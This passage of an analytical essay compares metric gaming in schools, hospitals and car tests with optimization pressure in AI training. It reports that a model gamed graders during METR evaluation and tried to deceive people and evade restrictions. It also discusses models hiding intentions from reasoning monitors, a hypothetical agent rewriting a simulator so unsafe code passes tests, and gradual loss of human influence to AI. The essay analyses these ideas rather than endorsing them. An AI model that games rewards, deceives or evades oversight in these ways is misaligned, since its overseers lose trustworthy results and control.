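The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in each case. Leaving out the cheating gave a very uncertain result because it removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Other test results and the long-term trend suggested to it that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so the highest figure is probably much too high. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

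This gaming happened during a test, when the scores no longer changed the model's weights. It shows that the model could find flaws in graders and often used them, but not that reinforcement learning had taught it to. METR believes that the prompts and exact wording of tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to deceive people or get around restrictions.

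### Whether better graders reduce gaming

If the capacity to game a measure matters in AI training as it did in New York's exams, better graders should reduce gaming. Gao and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since larger reward models trained on more comparisons held up better under optimization. Direct evidence from training commercial models is more limited.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes rule-based checks as resistant to manipulation. It also says that DeepSeek trained its reward model on data that included the reasoning behind each score as well as the score, and that this helps to mitigate reward hacking. These are a developer's reasons for its design. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with the old grader and with the new one, then comparing how often it gamed each.

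That comparison would need a reliable way to detect gaming. METR takes some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, but it worries that a future model with far fewer visible problems might have learned to hide them. It therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on the content of its written reasoning, because such training could create pressure to conceal its intentions. Without that training, developers can use the reasoning as a kind of audit measure. If they rewarded models for reasoning that looked honest, they could no longer tell whether a fall in detected cheating meant the models were cheating less.

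## Placing social metrics and AI training on one scale

KL divergence seems like the natural scale for comparing optimization pressure on schools and chatbots, because it applies to both test scores and a chatbot's answers.

### The same gain in nats

The bonuses in Andhra Pradesh raised maths scores by 0.27 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, their distribution must have moved at least 0.27²/2, or 0.036 nats. A chatbot that gives the better of two answers moves 0.19 nats, about five times that minimum. In the largest best-of-n test by Gao and colleagues, the chatbot gave the best of 60,000 answers and moved about 10 nats, roughly 270 times the minimum for the pupils' scores.

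Much of the 270-fold ratio in nats comes from squaring, so it does not show that the chatbot was under 270 times as much pressure. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, the best of 60,000 answers scores on average about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is 16 times the gain in Andhra Pradesh. Nats grow with the square of the gain, so 16 times the gain means about 250 times the nats.

The standard deviations also describe different things. The chatbot's describes the spread among answers the same model could have given to the same question, while the schools' describes the spread among pupils, much of which comes from family background and earlier schooling that a teacher can't change. A closer equivalent to the chatbot's spread would be the spread of average results a teacher might get from similar classes.

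If the standard deviation of these class averages is only 0.15 of the standard deviation among pupils, the same gain of 0.27 equals 1.8 standard deviations of class averages. That is 1.6 nats, about as far as choosing the best of 13 answers moves a chatbot. Under this assumption, the chatbot in the largest test seems to have moved only six times as far as the schools.

Both figures for the schools are correct, since the first is per pupil and the second is per class. If the scores of 44 pupils varied independently, the standard deviation of their average would be 1/√44, or 0.15, times that of individual scores, and 44 movements of 0.036 nats would add up to 1.6 nats for the class. Pupils in a class share a teacher and a neighbourhood, so class averages may vary more than this. If their standard deviation were 0.3 times that of individual scores, the movement would be 0.4 nats.

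The total changes again if a government extends the scheme to 100,000 teachers. If each teacher independently moved a class average by 1.6 nats, the total would be 162,000 nats. A chatbot that always chose the best of 60,000 answers would have to answer about 16,000 questions to reach the same total. But if all the class averages rose and fell together, the total would be only 1.6 nats.

The ratio of nats compares how much data it takes to detect optimization. Collecting the same average amount of evidence would take about 270 times as many pupils' scores as chatbot answers. The ratio doesn't measure how hard anyone tried or how close the proxy was to failing. The two figures also differ in what they cover. The 10 nats for the chatbot covers its whole answer, while 0.036 nats is the least that could explain the pupils' scores, and teachers may have changed their behaviour far more.

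Ratios are more useful when the unit and the reference distribution stay the same. In Andhra Pradesh, individual bonuses raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations and whole-school bonuses by 0.15, so individual bonuses moved pupils' scores about 3.5 times as far, measured in nats. Gao and colleagues warn that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods of optimization, and this applies even more strongly to comparing a chatbot with a school.

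### How much of Kentucky's gain was real

A second possible scale is the rise in the proxy score, which worked better than nats for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues plotted this rise against the gold reward, which they scaled to a standard deviation of 1. For a school test, one could similarly compare the gain on the official test (the proxy) with the gain on an independent test (the audit).

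In the 1990s, for example, Kentucky tested its pupils each year and judged schools by how much their results improved. According to Education Week (1998), teachers at successful schools could share millions of dollars in bonuses, while other schools could face sanctions such as outside intervention. Kentucky's pupils also took NAEP, a national test that carried no rewards or penalties for individual schools.

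*Exploring Data and Methods to Assess and Understand the Performance of SSI* (Lee, McIntire and Coladarci, 2004) compared the two tests in mathematics. Between 1992 and 1996, the share of fourth-graders who reached the "proficient" level rose from 5 to 14 per cent on the state test and from 13 to 16 per cent on NAEP, which sets its own proficient level. Among eighth-graders, the share rose from 13 to 28 per cent on the state test and from 14 to 16 per cent on NAEP. Neither NAEP rise was statistically significant.

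If scores follow a bell curve that moves without changing shape, these percentages imply that average state scores rose by about 0.56 standard deviations in fourth grade and 0.54 in eighth. NAEP scores rose by about 0.13 and 0.09, or roughly 23 per cent of the state gain in fourth grade and 16 per cent in eighth. Lee and colleagues used Cohen's h, a standard way to compare percentages, and found similar ratios. Their fourth-grade gains were 0.32 on state tests and 0.08 on NAEP, and their eighth-grade gains were 0.38 and 0.06.

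The rise in Kentucky's state scores was about 0.16 nats per pupil in fourth grade and 0.15 in eighth. Both are smaller than the shift in a chatbot's output from picking the better of two answers, yet most of the gain didn't appear on the audit. So a small shift in nats is weak evidence that a proxy still tracks what it is meant to measure.

Some of the gap may have innocent causes. Lee and colleagues point out that Kentucky linked each year's test to the previous year's, so small errors in the links could accumulate, whereas NAEP linked its 1992 test directly to its 1996 test. Kentucky also dropped multiple-choice questions during this period. But scores usually fall when a test's format changes, so this doesn't easily explain such a large rise.

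Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, found that teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. This is only the teachers' impression, but they had little reason to play down their own success.

Kentucky designed its test around the state's standards for what pupils should learn. Koretz argues in Education Week (2008) that scores can become inflated even on such a test if it is predictable enough to prepare for and teachers neglect other material that matters. A reward model that doesn't change during training is even more predictable, since the same scorer judges every attempt.

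### Higher stakes and larger gaps

If stakes caused Kentucky's gap, a state with lower stakes should have had a smaller one. Maine used its state test mainly to inform schools about their teaching, although it also published the results. Between 1992 and 1996, Maine's fourth-graders gained 0.39 standard deviations on the state test and 0.03 on NAEP. Its eighth-graders gained 0.34 on the state test and 0.16 on NAEP.

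The NAEP gain was thus about 8 per cent of the state-test gain in Maine's fourth grade, a smaller share than in Kentucky, and 47 per cent in its eighth grade, a larger share than in Kentucky. Lee and colleagues concluded that the results didn't consistently support the idea that higher stakes produce larger discrepancies. However, if the NAEP gain is subtracted from the state gain, Kentucky's gap was larger in both grades, at 0.43 and 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 and 0.18 in Maine. Kentucky's figures rely on a rough conversion to standard deviations.

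The fourth-grade result in Maine is particularly doubtful. Three-quarters of the gain came in a single year, just after the state replaced its multiple-choice questions with written ones. An error in linking the old and new tests could account for much of the gain. With only two states to compare, it is hard to say how much the stakes mattered.

National figures suggest that Kentucky was an extreme case. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) found that gains on state tests between 2009 and 2024 were about 0.05 standard deviations larger than gains on NAEP over each two-year period. Earlier research it cites found a difference of 0.08 in 26 states between 2003 and 2005, and about the same in four states in the 1990s. Kentucky's gap in mathematics was equivalent to more than 0.2 every two years.

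The audit test, NAEP, covers only a sample of pupils, and reardon and colleagues estimate that about half the variation in its two-year trends is noise. Averaging across states reduces the noise, but any one state's gain remains uncertain.

### One ratio is not a curve

Even an accurate ratio for Kentucky would not reveal what would happen under more pressure. In fourth grade, the state score rose by 0.56 standard deviations and NAEP by 0.13. Perhaps each rise of 0.1 on the state test had always brought about 0.023 on NAEP, in which case further rises would bring a little more learning. Or perhaps learning followed the curve

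NAEP gain = x − 1.36x²,

where x is the gain on the state test. On this curve, the early gains were almost entirely real. Learning peaked at 0.18 when the state score had risen by 0.37, and then started to fall. Both explanations fit Kentucky's figures, but only on the second would extra pressure reduce learning.

The second curve has the same shape as the best-of-n formula if the proxy score rises in proportion to the square root of KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues found to be only roughly true. At the peak of such a curve, the audited share of the total gain is half what it was at the start. An audit that confirms 50 per cent of a metric's gain could therefore come at a point where further optimization adds nothing.

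Researchers can restart a chatbot's training from the same point under weaker or stronger incentives, but nobody could do that with Kentucky's schools from 1992. The state has yearly scores on its own test, but the comparison has NAEP maths results only for 1992 and 1996. More years of results wouldn't fully isolate the effect of the pressure, because the pupils, the curriculum and the test also changed over time.

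Conclusions about Kentucky's reading results depend on which years are compared. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test but slipped slightly on NAEP, and Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the gains on the state test were "bogus". Between 1994 and 1998, the NAEP average rose from 211.6 to 217.5. The first period alone suggests that pupils' reading had not improved, while the later NAEP gain suggests a real improvement.

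The later rise was controversial because NAEP had excluded more pupils, 8.9 per cent in 1998 compared with 3.9 per cent in 1994, according to Wise. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that a second analysis still found the gain to be as large as originally reported. That analysis used state test results to adjust for the missing pupils, so it was not a completely independent check on the proxy.

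When a proxy and its audit use the same unit, the comparison doesn't need standard deviations. Surveys confirmed a little over half of the extra vaccinations that countries reported to Gavi, and fuel records confirmed about a third of the fall in official car emissions. These shares measure how much of the reported improvement was real. Treating a low share as proof of strong pressure would mean judging pressure by its results.

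### A profile of the four inputs

The four inputs avoid this circularity, though they don't combine into a single number. The table's second column contains reported facts, and the ratings in the last four columns are judgements based on those facts.

| Case | Reported facts | Stakes | Agents | Room to game | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour target | Managers' jobs at risk; fines of about $300 per late patient; 184 departments; admission stopped the clock; over six years | High | Medium | Medium | High |
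| Andhra Pradesh bonuses | About 3 per cent of pay; about 600 teachers; outside markers; two years | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Texas, lowest rating | Bad publicity and threats to jobs; too many weak pupils to exempt; annual ratings | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Kentucky state test | Teacher bonuses and sanctions; schools across the state; annual tests | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Europe's old car test | Potential fines averaging €1,250 a car; modified test cars; new rounds when models changed | High | Low | High | Medium |
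| New York's Regents exams | Diplomas depended on cutoffs; teachers marked their own school's papers | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Chatbot choosing the best of 60,000 answers | Score alone decided the answer; one model; no learning between attempts | High | Low to high | Medium | Low |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Scores changed the weights; 512 attempts per step; rules checked answers; 10,400 steps | High | Low to high | Low to medium | High |

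The AI cases have a range for the number of agents because it isn't clear whether to count one model or all of its attempts. Europe's carmakers rate low on number of agents because there were few of them, although each employed many engineers.

One case clearly ranks above another if it is at least as high on every input and higher on at least one. By this rule, the four-hour target, the Texas rating, Kentucky's test and the Regents exams involved more pressure than the bonuses in Andhra Pradesh. R1-Zero also ranks above the bonuses if each attempt counts as an agent, but not if the model counts as a single agent.

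Neither AI case ranks above the four-hour target. The chatbot with 60,000 answers had no time to learn, and R1-Zero probably had less room to game its maths problems than hospitals had to game their waiting times. A model trained for thousands of steps against a weak reward model could rank higher, because it would have more time to learn than the chatbot and more room to game its reward than R1-Zero.

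The same rating can cover very different cases. Six years of daily feedback amounts to about 2,200 rounds, while R1-Zero went through 10,400, yet both are rated high. "High" stakes also mean different things for a manager who might lose her job and a model whose weights will change. The ratings are therefore more reliable for comparing hospitals with schools than for comparing either with a chatbot.

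Knowing how a case ended can also influence its rating. If several raters who didn't know the outcomes ranked the four-hour target above Kentucky's test as often as below it, the order of those two cases would mean little.

### What the scales leave out

People often know what a metric is for. If a hospital rewards short waits, a nurse understands that the aim is to help patients and may refuse to send someone away untreated. Two hospitals with the same rewards and opportunities could therefore behave very differently. This knowledge doesn't always protect the metric. New York's teachers presumably knew what a pass was supposed to mean, but they raised marks anyway to help their students.

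A chatbot can usually explain what a test is for too, because its training data includes a lot of writing about tests. That may make it more likely to solve a problem honestly at first. But if a grader gives full marks to a trick, training reinforces the trick whether or not the model can explain why the trick is wrong.

The inputs only partly capture law and conscience. An observer can record the penalty for cheating and the risk of getting caught, but some people won't cheat whatever the reward. Jacob and Levitt found blatant cheating in only 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's classrooms each year, although many more teachers could presumably have altered an answer sheet. When people differ like this, a trick may spread slowly or stop with those willing to use it. A model may also tend to avoid certain tricks, but if training weakens that tendency, it does so in every copy at once. The law can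 punish the company that trained the model, but not the model itself.

Deliberate deception can make all three scales misleading. Suppose inspectors visit a school on 10 of 200 school days, and its teachers teach normally on those days but drill for the exam on the others. The inspectors' records will show a movement of 0 nats, and the audit will also look good if it depends on what the inspectors see. A list of inputs might include the opportunity to hide gaming from inspectors, but it can't show whether anyone is using that opportunity.

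Even for honest optimizers, the scales can fail to separate working harder from searching more widely. Aouad and colleagues describe KL divergence as a measure of "optimization effort", but choosing the best of 60,000 answers only finds a more unusual answer, with no extra effort put into any of them. The teachers in Andhra Pradesh, by contrast, seem to have worked harder at ordinary teaching.

The difference matters because a wide search is more likely to reach unusual options that the proxy scores wrongly. A school system can also search widely. If a ministry tried 1,000 teaching methods and required every school to use the one with the highest test scores, its choice of method would move by up to 5.9 nats, even if no teacher worked longer hours. The ministry would also be more likely than a teacher who only worked longer hours to end up with a method that raised scores without improving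 learning.

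## Whether weak pressure disqualifies a counterexample

None of these scales shows by how much AI training exceeds the pressure on a school or a hospital. People who dismiss surviving metrics because nobody pushed them hard may not need an exact figure, though. Their argument has four steps:

1. Serious drift appears only above some level of optimization pressure.
2. The metrics that survived stayed below that level.
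3. AI training will go above it.
4. Therefore the survivors are not evidence against the gradual failure that Christiano fears.

The conclusion follows only if all proxies fail at the same level of pressure. But better proxies can withstand more pressure, so AI training could apply far more than any school has faced without its own proxies failing.

### Whether drift needs strong pressure

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the best theoretical reason to expect a threshold. In one of its examples, an electricity provider lets a coding agent maintain the software that runs its grid. The agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A very capable agent loosens those limits and rewrites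 the simulator so that its code still passes, which risks a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted.

Their proof starts from two baselines: the best average result of behaviour chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes, and the average result of pursuing an arbitrary goal with full knowledge of the environment. They have in mind cases where the second is much worse. For example, an untrained robot falls over, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two baselines, so the best uninformed behaviour is safe by definition.

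They do prove that a perfectly competent agent will avoid catastrophe only if its proxy contains enough information about what the designer wants:

information needed ≥ (1/p) × KL(v‖b).

Rewards run from −1 to 1, v is the lowest average reward that isn't catastrophic, and b is the average reward from pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half a standard deviation. KL(v‖b) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and b. The chance that a capable agent could, if it tried, bring about the outcome that is easiest to achieve is p.

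If v is 0.5 and b is 0.01, the KL term is about 2.3 bits. If even the easiest outcome is attainable in only one in a billion environments, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Aouad and colleagues used at most 300,000 comparisons, which supply at most 300,000 bits. A reward model built from a language model also contains information about human wishes from the language model's training text, presumably much more than the comparisons supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the proxy to need far more than 290 megabytes, because they treat an outcome as a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify.

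The proof depends on strong conditions:

- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent then knows the environment and finds the best possible policy.
- The proxy rewards only outcomes, not the actions that led to them.
- The value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, or about which outcomes are attainable.

Real training doesn't exactly meet any of these conditions. Developers can collect fresh feedback, and chatbots don't find the best possible policy. The last condition is the least realistic, since someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will dislike one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the information needed may still be enormous. But they assume that the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none. A broad group such as "the grid keeps running as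 it does today" probably contains some outcomes the agent can reach. If p for such a group were one half, the minimum would fall to 4.7 bits, and the theorem would rule out almost nothing.

The theorem therefore makes a threshold plausible for an extremely capable agent with a fixed and uninformative proxy, but it doesn't show where that threshold lies for any real system. Marklund and colleagues also leave open what happens when developers stop training early and then freeze the model, as they often do when deploying AI systems.

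A second result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker pressure. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy will do better than uninformed behaviour at some amount of pressure, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. Their measure of pressure, λ, is the weight on the proxy reward relative to a penalty for KL divergence from the starting behaviour. The probability of each policy is then proportional to its starting probability times e^(λ × proxy reward).

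Suppose a system starts with 1,000 equally likely policies. 500 achieve nothing and score 0 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another 499 are helpful and score 1 on both. The last one exploits a loophole and scores 2 on the proxy and −1 on the true reward.

| Pressure (λ) | Chance of using the loophole | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.88 |
| 6 | 45% | 0.11 |
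| 10 | 98% | −0.96 |

This proxy works well until the pressure gets strong. If instead 500 policies were helpful and the other 500 used the loophole, the average true reward would start at 0 and fall to −0.46 at λ = 1, and even the slightest pressure would do harm. In general, a little pressure helps only if the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated among the policies the system starts with.

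Some social metrics resemble the second case. New York teachers inflated marks on a large scale, though their own rewards didn't explain it, and Texas schools exempted weak pupils for prestige and a small bonus. The pressure wasn't purely light in either case, because a New York student's diploma could depend on one mark and Texas published its ratings. Maine's state test had lower stakes, and its fourth-grade scores rose much more than audit scores did, but a change of test may explain much of that gap. These cases suggest that serious drift doesn't always need strong pressure, although none proves it.

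Strong pressure doesn't always ruin a proxy, either. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines a benign case, in which the proxy becomes less informative as selection gets stronger but the goal still reaches its maximum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) links the outcome to whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the proxy's errors. Suppose a charity compares projects that save from one life to thousands, and its estimates are rarely wrong by more than 30 lives. Picking the highest estimate will find an excellent project, however many projects the charity compares.

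### What "strong" means

The claim that pressure on the surviving metrics stayed below the dangerous level is circular if the only evidence for weak pressure is that they survived. The forecast about AI then becomes circular too, because saying that AI training will apply strong pressure would just mean that its proxies will fail.

If pressure is measured by the four inputs instead, some of the metrics that survived were under strong pressure, including the four-hour target and the pass rates of Texas schools at risk of the lowest rating. Someone can still argue that AI training applies more pressure than either, but not that these metrics survived because nobody cared about them.

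In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson mention AI researcher Ben Garfinkel's point that people seem to have used more and more proxies since the Industrial Revolution, and optimized them harder and harder, yet life has kept getting better. If so, the total pressure rose a great deal without causing the decline that Christiano's argument might suggest. But better technology could have improved people's lives even while many proxies drifted from the goals they stood for. People also replaced some proxies once they noticed them failing, so the record partly shows how well people correct proxies, not how much pressure an uncorrected proxy can take.

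### Whether AI training will go too far

Developers can choose to stop optimizing early. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, stopping at half the KL divergence at which performance on the goal peaked would have given up less than a tenth of the maximum gain. Marklund and colleagues interpret both early stopping and KL penalties as limits on how much an agent learns about its environment. They add that such limits also reduce the value an AI system can produce, so developers have a reason to loosen them.

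Early stopping in each training run doesn't limit the selection that happens afterwards. Suppose 100 companies each stop training in time, and customers then all move to the chatbot that is best at keeping them talking. Choosing the best of 100 can add as much as 3.6 nats of movement, and none of the companies controls that choice. Christiano's forecast covers this wider process as well as training, so a safe training run only partly answers it.

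Better proxies make it safe to apply more pressure, but developers may respond by pushing harder. On the most favourable assumption in Aouad and colleagues' theorem, 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit on useful movement from about 7 nats to 13. A developer who collected the larger set and trained the model to move 20 nats would be further past the limit than one who moved 10 nats with the smaller set.

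Human correction has no fixed limit of this kind. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually patch a reward to rule out a known failure, but they think there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Collecting new feedback during training would reduce the need for such a list, and their theorem doesn't cover systems that do this. How well this feedback works depends on how soon people notice a problem. Europe started replacing its car test eight years after it set emissions limits. AI developers can repair a grader much faster, but a capable model might also find the next flaw sooner.

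It is therefore plausible that AI training will exceed safe levels of optimization pressure, especially where developers compete and nobody checks the goal independently. But this is a forecast about what developers will do, and a large number of training steps or GPU-hours doesn't establish it.

### Perfectly rational agents

Robin Hanson objects that even unlimited skill at optimizing need not lead to disaster. In economics, an agent is someone you pay to act for you. Because you can't see everything the agent knows and does, you get less than you would from a perfect arrangement, and the agent may earn something extra, called an agency rent. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson finds it plausible that these losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If you lose £10 when an agent produces £100, you might lose £100 when a better agent produces £1,000, which would leave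 you with £900 before wages instead of £90.

Hanson notes that economists usually assume agents are perfectly rational and typically find limited losses in their models. He imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or kingdom. He argues that it is far from obvious the child would be worse off with more capable helpers. He thinks anyone who expects AI to be radically different needs to argue for that.

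In principal-agent models, a perfectly rational agent applies as much pressure as possible to whatever the contract rewards. If these models describe AI well, strong pressure alone should cause only modest losses. Carlier and Davidson reply that the principal in these models usually knows every action the agent could take.

Suppose a manager pays a worker 10 per cent of recorded output. Working produces £100 and costs the worker effort worth £5, so he comes out £5 ahead. Idling produces £20 with no effort, which earns him £2. He therefore works, and the manager keeps £90. Now suppose he could also tamper with the records. Tampering would cost him £1, make the records show £120 of output, and do £500 of damage. It would leave him £11 ahead, so a perfectly rational worker would do it. A worker who never thought of tampering would work instead, and the manager would be better off.

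A manager who foresaw this would have written a different contract, so a model that assumes she foresees everything can't show how much harm an unforeseen option would do. Carlier and Davidson also found that economists rarely model a principal who is less able than the agent. After a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, they knew of only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Hanson has said that such models exist and don't show huge added losses, but a reader who checked three papers he linked to found none with this combination.

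Hanson denied in the comments on their post that he had called the research strong evidence against very large losses, and repeated that he had only placed the burden of argument on those who expect AI to be different. He also called their criticism generic, because critics can accuse any theory of relying on unproven assumptions. A commenter who was probably also Hanson added that real principals are often unaware of what their agents could do, so economists would have had good reason to model this if it caused many of the problems they study. The reply was that economists had thought such models wouldn't teach much, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions.

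Hanson is right that a gap in the models isn't evidence of disaster, but an argument about the burden of proof can't fill the gap either. Regulators failed to rule out many ways of gaming Europe's car test. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that most of the measured fuel savings were false, but that emissions on the road still fell somewhat. This case shows that unforeseen ways of gaming a metric can account for most of its apparent gain without making things worse overall, at least when the agents are carmakers.

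Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario doesn't need unusually large agency rents. AI systems could earn ordinary ones and gradually build up influence, leaving people with a smaller share of it even if they were richer. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson recalled that Christiano had replied to his blog post by saying that he wasn't describing an agency problem and was worried about the redistribution of wealth. This baffled Hanson, who had thought Christiano's essay was entirely about agency failure. He added that any large social change can redistribute wealth. Still, small losses of influence can add up. If people lost 1 per cent of their remaining share each year, they would have half their original share after about 69 years. A metric's good performance over a decade is weak evidence about a process this slow.

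### Who enforces the contract

No contract can cover every situation. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) treats an AI system's reward as an incomplete contract, so designers can't be sure what the system is really optimizing. In contracts between people, courts and shared customs fill many of the gaps. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that Hanson's objection fails because the economic models take such institutions for granted, and these institutions might not be able to restrain advanced AI.

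Political history includes many agents whom no court could restrain. Edward V became king of England at age twelve in 1483, and his protector, the future Richard III, took the throne from him within three months. That is almost exactly the situation Hanson imagined. But advisers have also overthrown many adult rulers. To show that a gap in ability makes betrayal more likely, you would need to know whether child rulers lost power more often than adults in similar circumstances.

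Carlier and Davidson give Armstrong's point less weight. They expect that people who find they can't enforce contracts with AI systems will stop using them, and suggest that powerful AI systems could help with enforcement. A commenter on their post doubted that people would notice in time. Hanson came closest to answering Armstrong in 2023, in *What are reasonable AI fears*. He thought it quite unlikely that owners who heavily test and monitor profitable, powerful AI systems would fail to notice radical changes in them.

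This may be true of sudden changes, but Christiano's scenario is gradual. Owners who notice a problem also may not fix it if the system is making them money. As with the four-hour target, outcomes may depend less on the agents' skill than on their options and who is checking. The economic models are therefore best seen as evidence about strong pressure in well-guarded settings.

### How much a survivor should count

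We can judge a surviving metric as evidence by how much more likely it would be to survive if proxies were generally robust than if they were fragile. This is better than asking whether the metric is a valid counterexample, which invites a yes or no. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, not estimates from data.

| Pressure and result | Chance if proxies are robust | Chance if proxies are fragile | Which view the result favours |
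|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, survived | 0.99 | 0.95 | Robust, by 1.04 to 1 |
| Strong, survived | 0.70 | 0.20 | Robust, by 3.5 to 1 |
| Weak, failed | 0.01 | 0.05 | Fragile, by 5 to 1 |
| Strong, failed | 0.30 | 0.80 | Fragile, by 2.7 to 1 |

Someone undecided about whether proxies are robust would put the chance at 51 per cent after seeing a metric survive weak pressure, and at 78 per cent after seeing one survive strong pressure. On these numbers, about 30 independent metrics that survive weak pressure provide as much evidence as one that survives strong pressure. Weak pressure therefore makes a counterexample much less valuable, but not worthless.

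The same rule applies to failures. A metric that fails under weak pressure is stronger evidence of fragility than one that fails under strong pressure, because even a fragile proxy should usually survive weak pressure. People who discount infant mortality figures as a counterexample because nobody had much reason to distort them should also accept that a metric's collapse under enormous pressure is less surprising.

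Often we don't know how strong the pressure was. If strong and weak pressure were equally likely, the chance of survival would be 0.845 on the robust view and 0.575 on the fragile one, so survival would favour robustness by about 1.5 to 1. Survival is also reasonable evidence that the pressure was probably weak. On the fragile view, it lowers the chance of strong pressure from 50 to 17 per cent. But the ratio of 1.5 already allows for this, so relabelling the case as weak and cutting the ratio to 1.04 would count the survival twice.

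How an example was found also affects how strong it is as evidence. Suppose someone looks through 20 strongly pushed metrics and reports only one that survived. Even if proxies are fragile, the chance that at least one of the 20 survives is about 99 per cent, so finding one is almost no evidence against fragility. If the same case had been picked at random, it would count 3.5 to 1 against fragility. A spectacular failure that a critic found by searching is weak evidence for the same reason.

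These ratios concern proxies in general, and AI training might be different. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI proxies are robust or fragile for the same reasons as social metrics, and that otherwise the two are unrelated. A social metric that survived strong pressure would then favour robust AI proxies by only 1.4 to 1 for someone who started out undecided about both. Doubts about whether social metrics and AI proxies are comparable can therefore weaken the evidence as much as doubts about pressure.

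### Scoring the pressure before the outcome

A fair test would start with a list of targeted metrics chosen without regard to how they turned out. It might include every metric that a group of governments tied to rewards or penalties in certain years and that also has an audit measure. One team would describe each metric's rules without the results, and raters would score the four inputs separately from these descriptions. Raters would also note any metric they recognized, since someone who has read about Europe's car test can't easily forget what happened to it.

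A second team would look at the audit measures only after the raters had submitted their scores. It would need a definition of survival fixed in advance, such as an audit gain at least half as large as the metric's gain, measured in the same units. If there were enough years of data, it would also check whether the audit measure was still rising, because a large total gain can hide a recent fall.

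Both sides would have to write down their predictions before seeing the results. If serious drift needs strong pressure, nearly all metrics with low pressure scores should survive, and those with high scores should fail much more often. If the two groups survived equally often, something other than pressure would have to explain the failures, perhaps how much room there was to game each metric or how closely it tracked its goal. Because the raters score each input separately, the researchers could check which inputs correlate with failure.

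The test might not need many cases. Suppose the sides predicted survival rates of 70 and 20 per cent under strong pressure, as in the illustration, and the list included ten such metrics. Six survivals would favour the robust view by about 36 to 1, while four would favour the fragile view by about 2.4 to 1. These odds hold only if the cases are independent, so ten school tests from one country would count for less. If the sides made similar predictions, they would need far more cases, and might find that they disagree less about social metrics than about AI.
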